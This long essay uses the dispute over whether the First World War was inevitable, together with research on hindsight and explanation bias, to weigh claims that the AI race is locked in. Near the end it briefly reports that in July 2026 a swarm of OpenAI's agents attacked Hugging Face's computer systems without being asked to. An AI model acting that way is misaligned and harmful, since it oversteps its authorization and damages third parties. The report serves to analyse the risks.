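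How rare an event seems depends on how we describe it. Murders of Habsburg heirs were rarer than quarrels between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. A murder of a Habsburg heir by a nineteen-year-old on a Sunday was rarer still, but Princip's age and the day of the week made no difference to what followed. A fair description includes only the features that were needed to bring about the war. Lebow lists six effects of the assassination that he thinks were needed, while Thompson thinks less would have been enough. The assassination's rarity cannot settle their disagreement, because they would first have to agree on which features to count.

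Goertz and Levy also point out that when one event makes the next almost certain, we usually give more weight to the earlier one. Many historians have thought that the German invasion of Belgium made British entry into the war unavoidable, so they regard the invasion as the more important cause. Trachtenberg makes a similar argument about mobilization. If leaders understood that a general mobilization meant war, then they chose war when they ordered one, and the mobilization plans did not force them into it.

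We can also weigh a cause by asking what produced it. If rivalries in the Balkans were bound to lead to a murder like the one at Sarajevo sooner or later, the murder was partly an effect of those rivalries, and they deserve most of the weight. The murder deserves more weight if it was a fluke. Asking how the assassination came about is a better way to compare it with the underlying causes than asking which was necessary, since the war may well have needed both.

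### Lebow's two alternative centuries

In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Lebow imagines two versions of the twentieth century, going far beyond the summer of 1914. *What If World War I Had Never Happened?*, the historian Gavriel Rosenfeld's review in The Forward, explains that they diverge mainly because of German politics. In the better version, Germany becomes a democracy and the world is fairly peaceful, with several centres of power. In the worse one, Germany becomes more authoritarian and continuing rivalry ends in a nuclear war in Europe.

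Some of the book's predictions are very detailed. Lebow expects that without the First World War there would have been no Hitler and no Holocaust, and that Europe's Jews would have prospered, although pogroms would have continued in the east. In the United States, he expects that Jews, black people and women would have taken longer to gain acceptance. He also predicts that Henry Kissinger and Isaac Asimov would never have emigrated to America.

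In his Times Higher Education review, Richard Evans objects that writers like Lebow begin by saying that history is governed by chance, but become "rigidly determinist" once they have changed one event, letting it lead straight to a series of others as if no further accidents could happen. Evans also thinks that most counterfactual history is wishful thinking, which he argues at greater length in his book *Altered Pasts* (2013). He finds Lebow's darker scenarios weaker than the hopeful ones. He also argues that Lebow's method must be arbitrary if it can produce such contradictory versions of the century from a single event.

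The objection to long chains is a strong one, and simple arithmetic shows why. Rosenfeld describes a route by which Israel might have come into existence without either world war. It has roughly five steps:

1. The Ottoman Empire avoids a military defeat and keeps Palestine.
2. Arab revolts later drive it out.
3. Britain becomes the most influential of the European states that move in.
4. Tension between Jews and Palestinians turns into war.
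5. The Jewish side wins, because it faces no Jordanian legion and no invasion from Egypt.

Suppose, generously, that each of the five steps in the story has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the steps before it have happened. Each step looks likely on its own, but the chance of all five happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent, so the story is about twice as likely to fail at some step as to happen as told.

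| Number of steps | 90 per cent each | 80 per cent each | 50 per cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 73 per cent | 51 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5 | 59 per cent | 33 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 8 | 43 per cent | 17 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A reader may accept each step of a counterfactual story and not notice how unlikely the whole has become. Added detail makes this worse, because it makes the story more vivid while giving it more ways to be wrong.

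### Lebow's replies

Lebow had made the same point about long chains fourteen years before Evans's review. He imagined Mozart living to sixty-five and developing a new style that held back romanticism. Nationalism would then have been weaker, and Europe would have avoided both world wars and the Holocaust. Lebow counted at least five steps in this story and noted that even if each had a 50 per cent chance, the whole had only a 3 per cent chance.

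Lebow also used the point against Ferguson, who suggested in *The Pity of War* that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, a victorious Germany might have turned the continent into something like today's European Union. Lebow argues that for this to happen, Germany would have had to beat Russia as well as France, organize Europe in a way that benefited its neighbours, want no more conquests and become politically liberal. Its neighbours would also have had to accept its leadership. According to Lebow, Ferguson gives no argument for these steps, and so merely replaces the history we know with another that looks just as fixed.

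Lebow finds a different fault in Ferguson's suggestion that a larger German army might have prevented the war by making Germany feel safer. France and Russia would probably have enlarged their armies in response. If each had added only half as many men as Germany, the German generals would have been no better off. A larger army might also have made German leaders more confident of winning and so more willing to fight.

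Chance events could have upset Lebow's two alternative centuries as easily as Ferguson's victorious Germany. Lebow can only defend them by saying that he isn't predicting either one. In 2000 he wrote that the long-term effects of a change are unpredictable, and that authors should say whether they mean one specific alternative world, a set of similar worlds, or any world other than the real one. On this view, we should expect his two centuries to contradict each other. If history is contingent, it remained so after 28 June 1914, and one small change could have led to very different outcomes.

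This answers the charge of determinism well, but it is a weaker defence of the detail, because if dozens of other centuries were just as likely, reading about these two teaches us little about 1914. Lebow values counterfactuals largely because they open people's minds to other possibilities. His book may well do that, but it cannot show whether a world without the war would have been better or worse.

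Evans's criticism is much weaker against the claim that there would have been no war in 1914, because that claim covers only a few weeks and does not depend on what became of Germany, Palestine or Henry Kissinger. Evans disputes it on other grounds, as he thinks chance plays a much larger part in the fates of individuals than in large events such as Europe's rush into war. His view that the Austro-Serbian conflict would have gone on without the murder is also a counterfactual, though a short and cautious one.

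The arithmetic of chains also applies to the claim that a great war would have come anyway. For another Balkan crisis to become a great war, Vienna would have had to want war, Germany to support it, Russia to refuse to give way, mediation to fail, and the fighting to spread to the west. If each of those five steps had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would again be 33 per cent. But Hinsley did not say which crisis would lead to war, and over three such crises the chance of at least one great war would have been about 70 per cent.

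## How knowing the outcome makes it look inevitable

Tests for sound counterfactuals rely on judgements of what was plausible, and everyone who now makes those judgements about 1914 knows that war came. Psychologists have spent fifty years studying how such knowledge produces hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable or inevitable once we know it than it looked beforehand. If historians share this tendency, the war may look inevitable to them partly because they know it happened.

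### The British and the Gurkhas

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war they were unlikely to know about. In November 1814, British forces in India attacked the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding across the frontier. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and suited to fighting in the mountains. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, and British officers learned caution only after several defeats. The students estimated from the passage how likely each of four outcomes had been.

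One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that stated the result. Each group read a different result, so three of the four were false. The table shows the average answers of 100 English-speaking students, randomly divided into five groups of twenty.

| Result | Chance given by students who read no result | Chance given by students who read that this was the result |
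|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gurkha victory | 21 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |

The British in fact won. But students who read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in either kind of stalemate, also rated the result they had read as more likely than students who read no result did. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average chance if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He called the effect "creeping determinism".

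The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. In one set of students, those who thought the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. The caution explains how the army recovered if the British won, but it is a minor detail if they lost.

Only about 2 per cent of the students who knew an outcome gave it a 100 per cent chance. The experiment therefore helps to explain why someone might overestimate the chance of a great war in 1914, but much more would be needed to explain Hinsley's near-certainty.

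Fischhoff then tested whether people could set their knowledge aside. He told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not been told. The Gurkha war was a partial exception, because two of its four results rose and two fell, which he attributed to sampling error. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had not known what happened. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

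That third task resembles a historian's attempt to work out how dangerous the July crisis looked to Sir Edward Grey. The historian has a great advantage over the students, because Grey left letters and telegrams. The risk of hindsight bias is greatest where the documents don't record what an official thought and the historian has to imagine it.

### Nixon's travels and later replications

People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to events they believed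 had not. They had forgotten most of their surprises. More of the events they originally rated very unlikely had happened than their estimates implied, but almost none of the events they remembered rating very unlikely had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replications kept by the open-science organisation FORRT, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher chance than about 73 per cent of the people who did not know it. Another entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records that Chen and colleagues also found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people who judged whether a scientific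 result would occur again.

Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failed replication that FORRT lists is a 2024 study by Pinto, which has a similar title and an almost identically worded finding, so the two may report the same data. Some leading researchers have also become more cautious. Hartmut Blank and colleagues write in a 2026 paper, quoted by Rubin, that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated".

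The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary with the task and the people, so we cannot take a figure from these experiments and subtract it from a historian's estimate. Historians who have studied a war for years also differ greatly from students who have read 150 words about one. Historians' greater knowledge should protect them from the bias, but they have also known the outcome since they first learned about the war.

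### Unforeseeable and inevitable

Researchers use the term "hindsight bias" for several different judgements. Suppose a café closes after a year. The owner may remember expecting trouble when she was confident, which is an error of memory. She may think anyone could have predicted the failure from her accounts, which is a judgement of foreseeability. Or she may think no café could have survived on that street, which is a judgement of inevitability.

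*Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), a survey of the research, suggests that different mental processes cause these effects. For example, people who learn that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remember their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they were, but they don't conclude that the tower had to be that height. The survey also cites a study in which people looking back on Leipzig's failed Olympic bid saw the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. *Depressive Symptoms and Cognitions of Foreseeability and Inevitability of Personal Events* (Rothfeld, Bayen and Schaper, 2026) likewise treats "I didn't see it coming" and "It was bound to happen" as separate thoughts, both of which can help people manage their emotions.

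Frederick Dickinson, who wrote the chapter on Japan in Afflerbach and Stevenson's volume, found that the outbreak of war in Europe in 1914 surprised Japanese commentators, but that they were soon calling it inevitable. The outbreak probably taught them something about how the alliances worked in practice, but they can hardly have had time to establish that no plausible change would have prevented the war. Their case also shows that people's surprise alone cannot refute a claim of inevitability.

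Calling a disaster inevitable can also be a comfort. If the war was bound to happen, nobody has to ask what they might have done to stop it. Princip had an obvious motive to believe that Germany would have found another excuse for war, as did any minister who had been in office that July.

Knowing about the war shifted people's judgement in different directions, however. People who looked back on the pre-war years as a golden age made Europe seem safer than many had felt it to be at the time.

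### The same facts in a different story

*I knew it all along* summarises a theory by the psychologists Nestler, Blank and von Collani that explains why people judge outcomes to be inevitable. When people learn that something has happened, they look for its causes to understand it. They look mainly for facts that fit the outcome, and give those facts more weight than the rest. They then join them into an account of how the outcome came about, which makes it seem to follow naturally from the causes they have chosen.

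Fischhoff suggests that people may also work backwards from the outcome, like someone solving a maze from the exit. A person working backwards can easily miss the places where someone starting from the entrance could have got lost. A historian who begins with the German invasion of Belgium can trace it back to the war plan, then to the Franco-Russian alliance, and then to the war of 1870–71. At each step the cause is plain enough. But a diplomat in 1871 could not have predicted these events, because France might have remained without an ally.

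If Franz Ferdinand had come home safely and the great powers had stayed at peace until 1920, historians would now be explaining why peace had lasted. They could point to the London meetings that had contained the Balkan Wars, the end of serious naval competition between Britain and Germany, and the German chancellor's need for the Social Democrats' support. They would also cite the Russian railways, but as the reason German generals gave up hope of a quick victory and turned to defence. The railways would have made Germany more cautious, as the French had hoped.

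Nearly all the facts in that explanation were also true in the real 1914. They get less attention because they did not prevent the war. The railways could help to explain either war or peace.

People recorded some of the war's underlying causes before it began, so later historians did not invent them. Moltke, for example, was already worried about Russia's growing strength and pressing for war because of it. But people also recorded forces that favoured peace. In May 1914 Moltke complained that hopes of British neutrality were holding Germany back. We need to ask how strong both kinds of force looked before the outcome was clear, and historians have usually spent more effort on the forces for war.

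### What happens when experts imagine alternatives

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics judge counterfactuals. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain many separate cases, such as the rule that states join forces against any power that threatens to dominate them. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred to have questions settled were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out very differently.

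This finding suggests that scholars who disagree about Sarajevo may be reacting less to the evidence about it than to their general views of how history works. A power transition theorist will find it easier than someone who distrusts general laws to believe that Princip's success made little difference. We can't tell from it who was right, because an expert may reject an alternative out of stubbornness or because she has a good theory that rules it out.

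Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether experts would change their minds if they thought harder about the alternatives. One experiment was on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some experts estimated the overall chance of a more violent ending. Others considered the violent endings in more detail, separating a local clash from one that spread, and conventional fighting from nuclear war. Those who went into detail gave the violent endings a higher total probability, so the peaceful ending looked less inevitable. Another experiment, on the rise of the West, also led experts to take alternatives more seriously. Neither experiment was about 1914, so we can apply the results to the July crisis only by analogy.

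The same exercise can make estimates incoherent. Suppose a historian thinks the July crisis had a 60 per cent chance of ending in a great war, which leaves 40 per cent for all other outcomes. We then ask the historian to estimate the chance of each of those outcomes separately.

| Possible ending of the July crisis | Historian's estimate |
|---|---|
| A great war | 60 per cent |
| Austria-Hungary accepts a diplomatic success without fighting | 20 per cent |
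| Austria-Hungary defeats Serbia while Russia stays out | 25 per cent |
| Austro-Hungarian troops stop in Belgrade and the powers hold a conference | 20 per cent |
| Total | 125 per cent |

The crisis could have ended in only one of these ways, so the estimates should add up to no more than 100 per cent. They add up to more because, when we concentrate on one ending, we think of reasons why it could have happened and forget the other endings. We then raise our estimate for that ending without lowering the others. Scaling the estimates down to a total of 100 per cent would put a great war at 48 per cent, but that assumes the historian inflated all four in the same proportion. If the historian inflated only the alternatives, 60 per cent may have been right.

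So imagining alternatives can correct a bias towards inevitability and then create one towards contingency. Lebow's work on 1914 is open to this danger. He lists many ways in which the archduke might have survived, and as the list grows, his death seems less and less likely. But a growing list of ways in which a great war might still have begun, such as a collapse in Albania, a second assassination or a quarrel over Constantinople, would make peace seem unlikely too.

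Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why an event happened and how it might not have, then trying to reconcile the answers. For 1914, this would mean describing the routes to war and the routes to peace in equal detail. A writer who imagines only one kind of route has little protection against either bias. Considering both doesn't remove the problem completely, because someone still has to decide how many routes to describe and when to stop.

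### Being too sure of the cause

In *Bound to Happen* (2019), the historian Aroop Mukharji and the economist Richard Zeckhauser describe a related mistake called "explanation bias", the tendency to be more certain about historical causes than the evidence justifies. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes people too sure that they could have predicted an event. Someone may remember that the war astonished her and still be far too confident that the alliances caused it.

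They give the example of two old men, George and Ralph, who are equally ill with the same disease. George recovers and lives for several years, but Ralph dies, and a post-mortem finds that the disease overwhelmed his heart. The finding explains Ralph's death well, but it does not show that he was certain to die, because George was just as ill and survived. Similarly, the tension between the alliances may help to explain the war of 1914, but the powers had stayed at peace under much the same tension during the crisis of 1912–13.

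Mukharji and Zeckhauser looked for the bias in coverage of the 2016 American presidential election by searching three national newspapers from the thirty days before and after Donald Trump's unexpected victory. The number of articles that mentioned "working-class men", a group they expected to favour Trump, rose from 97 to 182. The number that mentioned "suburban women", a group they expected to favour Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. Terms such as "populism" and "globalization" appeared in two and a half to three times as many articles after the election as before. Yet the result had depended on very narrow margins in a few critical states, and the country would have had the same voters if Clinton had won.

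This is suggestive, but the counts do not measure how certain the reporters were. Some of the change was ordinary reporting, because newspapers have good reason to write about the people who elected the winner and, as Mukharji and Zeckhauser accept, an election produces new information about who voted for whom.

Political scientists joke that anyone with a theory about the causes of war should be sure to use the First World War as a supporting case. The war had so many possible causes that it can support dozens of competing theories, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. If a theory would have seemed to fit 1914 whether or not it was true, we learn almost nothing from the fit.

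Mukharji and Zeckhauser suggest three reasons why even professional historians fall into the bias. Historians often have strong beliefs about what drives human affairs and see those causes everywhere. A clear story earns more praise than a careful account of probabilities. And most people find it uncomfortable to keep several rival explanations in mind. Readers may be more vulnerable than writers, because they know less about the explanations the writer left out.

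They suggest some modest remedies, which they call speculative. Readers should look at accounts from different periods. This is especially useful for 1914, since historians have at various times stressed decades of rivalry, a German bid for power and a failure of judgement in July. All three accounts explain the same outcome, so a reader who knows them is less likely to find any one of them obvious. Historians should look for evidence against their own theories as skilfully as they look for evidence that supports them. They should also set out what people at the time did not know, consider which futures those people had in mind, and test rival explanations against one another.

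For example, a historian who thinks that fear of Russia drove Germany to war should look at December 1912, when Germany already had that fear but still helped to restrain Austria-Hungary. A historian who blames the Sarajevo murders should ask why Austria-Hungary had come close to war several times without them. Readers can be just as overconfident when they explain the war by the driver's wrong turn, which is a much more vivid explanation than a railway timetable.

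Blank and colleagues report that warning people about the bias has had limited success. Asking them to think of reasons why events might have turned out differently has sometimes worked better, but it usually takes researchers a lot of effort to reduce the bias much.

### When the outcome is evidence

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that psychologists have been too quick to call all this a mistake. He gives two reasons why it can be rational to think an event more predictable after it has happened. First, we may learn from the event something about the evidence people had at the time. If a train derails, for instance, the railway's employees had probably seen more signs of danger than a juror hears about in court. Second, we are often unsure what our own evidence implies, and the event may help us interpret it.

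His argument applies to 1914. Suppose that in June we think Europe is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 90 per cent chance of a great war, or safe, with a 10 per cent chance. Our overall estimate of the chance of war is therefore 50 per cent, and war then breaks out.

| | Dangerous Europe | Safe Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Our credence before the outbreak | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Chance of war on this view | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
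| Our credence after the outbreak | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |

Out of every hundred cases like this, we would expect fifty wars, forty-five in a dangerous Europe and five in a safe one. Once we know that war has come, we should therefore be 45/50, or 90 per cent, confident that Europe was dangerous. If we now estimate how likely war had been in June, we get 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10, or 82 per cent. We are right to raise our estimate from 50 to 82 per cent, because we have learned something about what the chance in June probably was, even though the chance itself has not changed.

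The size of the rise depends on how unsure we were about the chance of war. If the two possible chances had been 60 and 40 per cent, our estimate would have risen only from 50 to 52 per cent. In general, the new estimate equals the old one plus the variance of the possible chances divided by the old estimate. In the first example the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.32, a rise of 32 points. Someone who knew that the chance was exactly 50 per cent would have no reason to change it, just as one head gives us no reason to doubt a coin we know to be fair.

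Estimates by people who have seen different outcomes can each be correct and still add up to more than 100 per cent. If peace had lasted in the example above, the same reasoning would have put the earlier chance of peace at 82 per cent, so the estimates for war and peace add up to 164 per cent. In the Gurkha experiment, the four groups' estimates for the results they had read about add up to about 171 per cent. That total alone therefore doesn't show that the students reasoned badly. Fischhoff accepted that people can properly learn from an outcome, and that nobody can say for certain what the chances of a unique event were, but he doubted that his students were learning in this way.

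This defence is harder to apply to the Nixon study, because the people in it were recalling numbers they had actually given. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to such cases. If I have forgotten how likely I thought something was, and I trust my own judgement, then learning that it happened is a reason to raise my guess about what I thought. This reasoning is sound, but a well-judged guess about a forgotten forecast should be too low about as often as it is too high. The Nixon forecasters tended to err in one direction, which suggests that they adjusted their guesses too far or trusted their judgement too much.

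When people change their estimates after an outcome, some of the change may well be real learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found that hindsight bias went together with better estimates about new objects of the same kind. In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Mikkel Gerken (2024) replies to Hedden that psychologists often already recognise his principles and use them in their explanations. Hedden himself calls his defence partial. People may still change their estimates by too much, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

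Historians of 1914 can easily count the outcome twice. Suppose a historian knows that war came and, without noticing, lets that knowledge lead her to read the pre-war evidence as pointing to a dangerous Europe. Her estimate of the earlier chance of war has already risen from 50 to 82 per cent. If she then treats the outbreak of war as further support and repeats the calculation, her credence in a dangerous Europe rises to nearly 99 per cent and her estimate of the earlier chance of war to 89 per cent. The extra 7 points have no basis, because she has learned nothing new. It would be safer to assess the pre-war evidence first, as nearly as possible in the way people could have read it then, and bring in the outcome once at the end.

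Even an estimate of 89 per cent would fall short of inevitability, and the most dangerous Europe in this example still had a one in ten chance of peace. We also learn little from the outbreak about whether small changes would have prevented it, because we have seen only what happened without them. War might have been likely because almost any crisis would have started it, or because the one crisis that could start it was likely to occur. We would expect a war in either case, so we cannot tell from the outbreak which explanation is right.

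We should therefore be less confident than Hinsley that another crisis would soon have led to war without the assassination at Sarajevo, because knowing that the war happened makes his view seem better supported than it is. But correcting for hindsight can only lower our estimate of how likely the war was, and even an unlikely war need not have depended on Princip. To show that it did, we need evidence about what would have changed if he had missed, such as Austria-Hungary's earlier decisions not to attack Serbia while Franz Ferdinand was alive.

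## What the 1914 dispute implies for claims that the AI race is locked in

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often sound like arguments about 1914. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are building increasingly capable AI systems, and Chinese companies are competing with them. The American and Chinese governments both see the technology as a source of national power. Many people call this a race, and some believe its course, or even its result, is already fixed.

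They may mean any of four things by that:

1. The capabilities of AI systems will keep advancing.
2. Companies and governments will race instead of coordinating.
3. The race will end in catastrophe.
4. Whoever leads the race will win decisively.

These claims need different evidence, and the last two are hard to reconcile because a bad enough catastrophe would leave no winner. The dispute about 1914 suggests three questions to ask about each: how many separate paths lead to the outcome, how small a change would prevent it, and whether the pressures behind it grow or fade with time. For 1914, Lebow argued that almost every path to war ran through the assassination at Sarajevo, that there would have been no war if Franz Ferdinand's driver had stayed on the quay, and that Germany's reasons for fighting would have faded by 1917.

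### Progress with many developers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects rapid progress to continue. He points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years AI systems went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September 2026 he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He gave this as a reason to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But that November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

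US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree that the AI race is locked in. They have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). A ban is worth proposing only if governments could enforce it.

By Lebow's standard, general progress looks hard to prevent, because so many developers are pursuing it. Amodei writes that in about 2016 he was asking himself whether to work in AI. If he had gone back to biology, Anthropic might never have existed, but OpenAI and Google would still be building AI systems. If each of six leading developers had an even chance of giving up next year, independently of the others, the chance of all six giving up would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent.

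But the developers are not independent, because they all need advanced chips. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl noted in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the United States and its allies dominated the chip supply chain. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably still many years behind in developing its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had just tightened its restrictions on China, including on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the governments that control the supply withheld chips from everyone, they would block nearly all the paths at once.

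Cutting off the chips would be more than a small change, because leaders would have to want something they now reject. President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", his administration's name for AI (short for "superintelligence"), as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Schroeder ruled out changes of this kind as implausible for 1914. They are more plausible for AI, because members of Congress are already asking for a ban.

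The first claim is also safer the less progress it predicts. The best AI systems of 2028 will very likely be more capable than those of 2026. Progress is much less certain to continue at its present speed until AI systems surpass people at everything, because research may become harder or more expensive even if nobody decides to stop it.

### Why companies and governments race

Even if AI keeps advancing, companies and governments could still agree on how fast to go and what precautions to take. One obstacle is that they cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this problem in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear programmes need large facilities that outsiders can observe. But military and civilian AI systems often work the same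 way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

Vaynman and Volpe think ordinary arms control is therefore unsuitable. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognizable, for example by requiring them to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of profitable markets.

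Competition between companies is another obstacle. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell them why, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence and so induces others to do the same. He thinks the safer practices don't justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's badly inadequate.

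People who race may still be reading their incentives correctly. The made-up scores below rate each result for the United States, and higher scores are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The United States races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States scores 10p on average by holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p, by racing. Holding back is better if p is greater than two-thirds. If China faces the same scores, each government should do whatever it expects the other to do. Both could safely hold back, but if both believed that a race was locked in, each would score higher by racing, and their belief would cause the race.

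If racing while China holds back is worth 12 instead of 8, racing scores 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, which is more than 10p whatever the value of p. Both governments should then race even if they trust each other completely, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading leaders that the race is not inevitable would not stop it. Someone would have to change the scores, for example with inspections and penalties for cheating.

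The two cases differ only in how much a country gains by racing alone. So the claim that racing is locked in depends partly on the claim that the leader would win decisively.

### Would the leader win?

A small lead could become very valuable if AI systems speed up AI research. Imagine two companies, one always six months behind the other. If the capability of their systems doubles every year on some measure, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, it is 64 times as capable.

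Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI systems is for American companies to stay ahead. Both assume that who is ahead matters a great deal, but neither says the leader would win permanently.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, and could never test its plan under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect important systems from computer networks. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

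This is a good argument against the leader winning a decisive military victory over China, Russia or the United States. It is less relevant to whether a leader could dominate the world economy, or countries without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't apply to a company that has fallen too far behind its competitors to catch up.

The atomic bomb is a close historical comparison. The United States built it first, but its monopoly lasted only four years. Belfield and Ruhl point out that the Soviet Union got its bomb so quickly partly by stealing American secrets. AI companies also have secrets that rivals could steal, so a leader may not keep its lead long enough to use it. On present evidence, the claim of decisive victory is the least well supported of the four, although a sudden acceleration in AI research would make it more plausible.

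### Mistaken races

Governments can also race because they misjudge their rivals. Belfield and Ruhl describe two cases in which American experts believed they were in a desperate race and later learned they were not.

In the late 1950s many Americans thought the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and they pressed for a rapid build-up. An American intelligence estimate of 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Others had sidelined the army and navy officials who doubted the "missile gap". The build-up hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

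The other case is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who worked on it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had both urged the American government to act, later regretted their part.

Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. A decision to race can therefore be reasonable when it is made, even if it later proves mistaken. Two examples are too few to show how often fears of a race are mistaken, and Belfield and Ruhl do not claim that they usually are. They advise gathering better intelligence and listening to people who doubt those fears.

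That may be harder for AI than it was for missiles. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom they cite, warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so provoke others into pursuing something that may be impossible. The information governments do have is also hard to interpret. If China is many years behind in chips, as Bessent says, the United States may have time to slow down. But he also says hackers are already using Chinese AI systems in cyberattacks, so a country with worse chips can still be dangerous.

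The political scientist Joseph Nye made a related point in *1914 Revisited?* (Project Syndicate, 2014) about writers who compared the rivalry between the United States and China with that between Britain and Germany before 1914. He thought such comparisons useful as a warning but dangerous when they made war look inevitable, because "the belief that it is can become one of its causes". A government that expects war builds up its forces and sees less point in compromise. Its rival feels threatened and arms as well, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. The clearest example from 1914 is Moltke, who wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong.

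Fear of a rival's AI could work the same way. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that peace depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is correct that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack first if it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain that ability.

Nye goes too far when he writes that war is never inevitable, since a continental war was all but certain by the evening of 30 July 1914. He is also writing about war, whereas companies may race for profit without expecting a war. But he also notes that after the war began, both Bethmann Hollweg and Grey came to think that nobody could have prevented it, and he suspects that Bethmann Hollweg was excusing himself. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has a similar motive to call stopping infeasible, so he is not a neutral observer.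 He may still be right, and he has argued for a slowdown that could cost his company money.

### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 provide better evidence on whether restraint is possible. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

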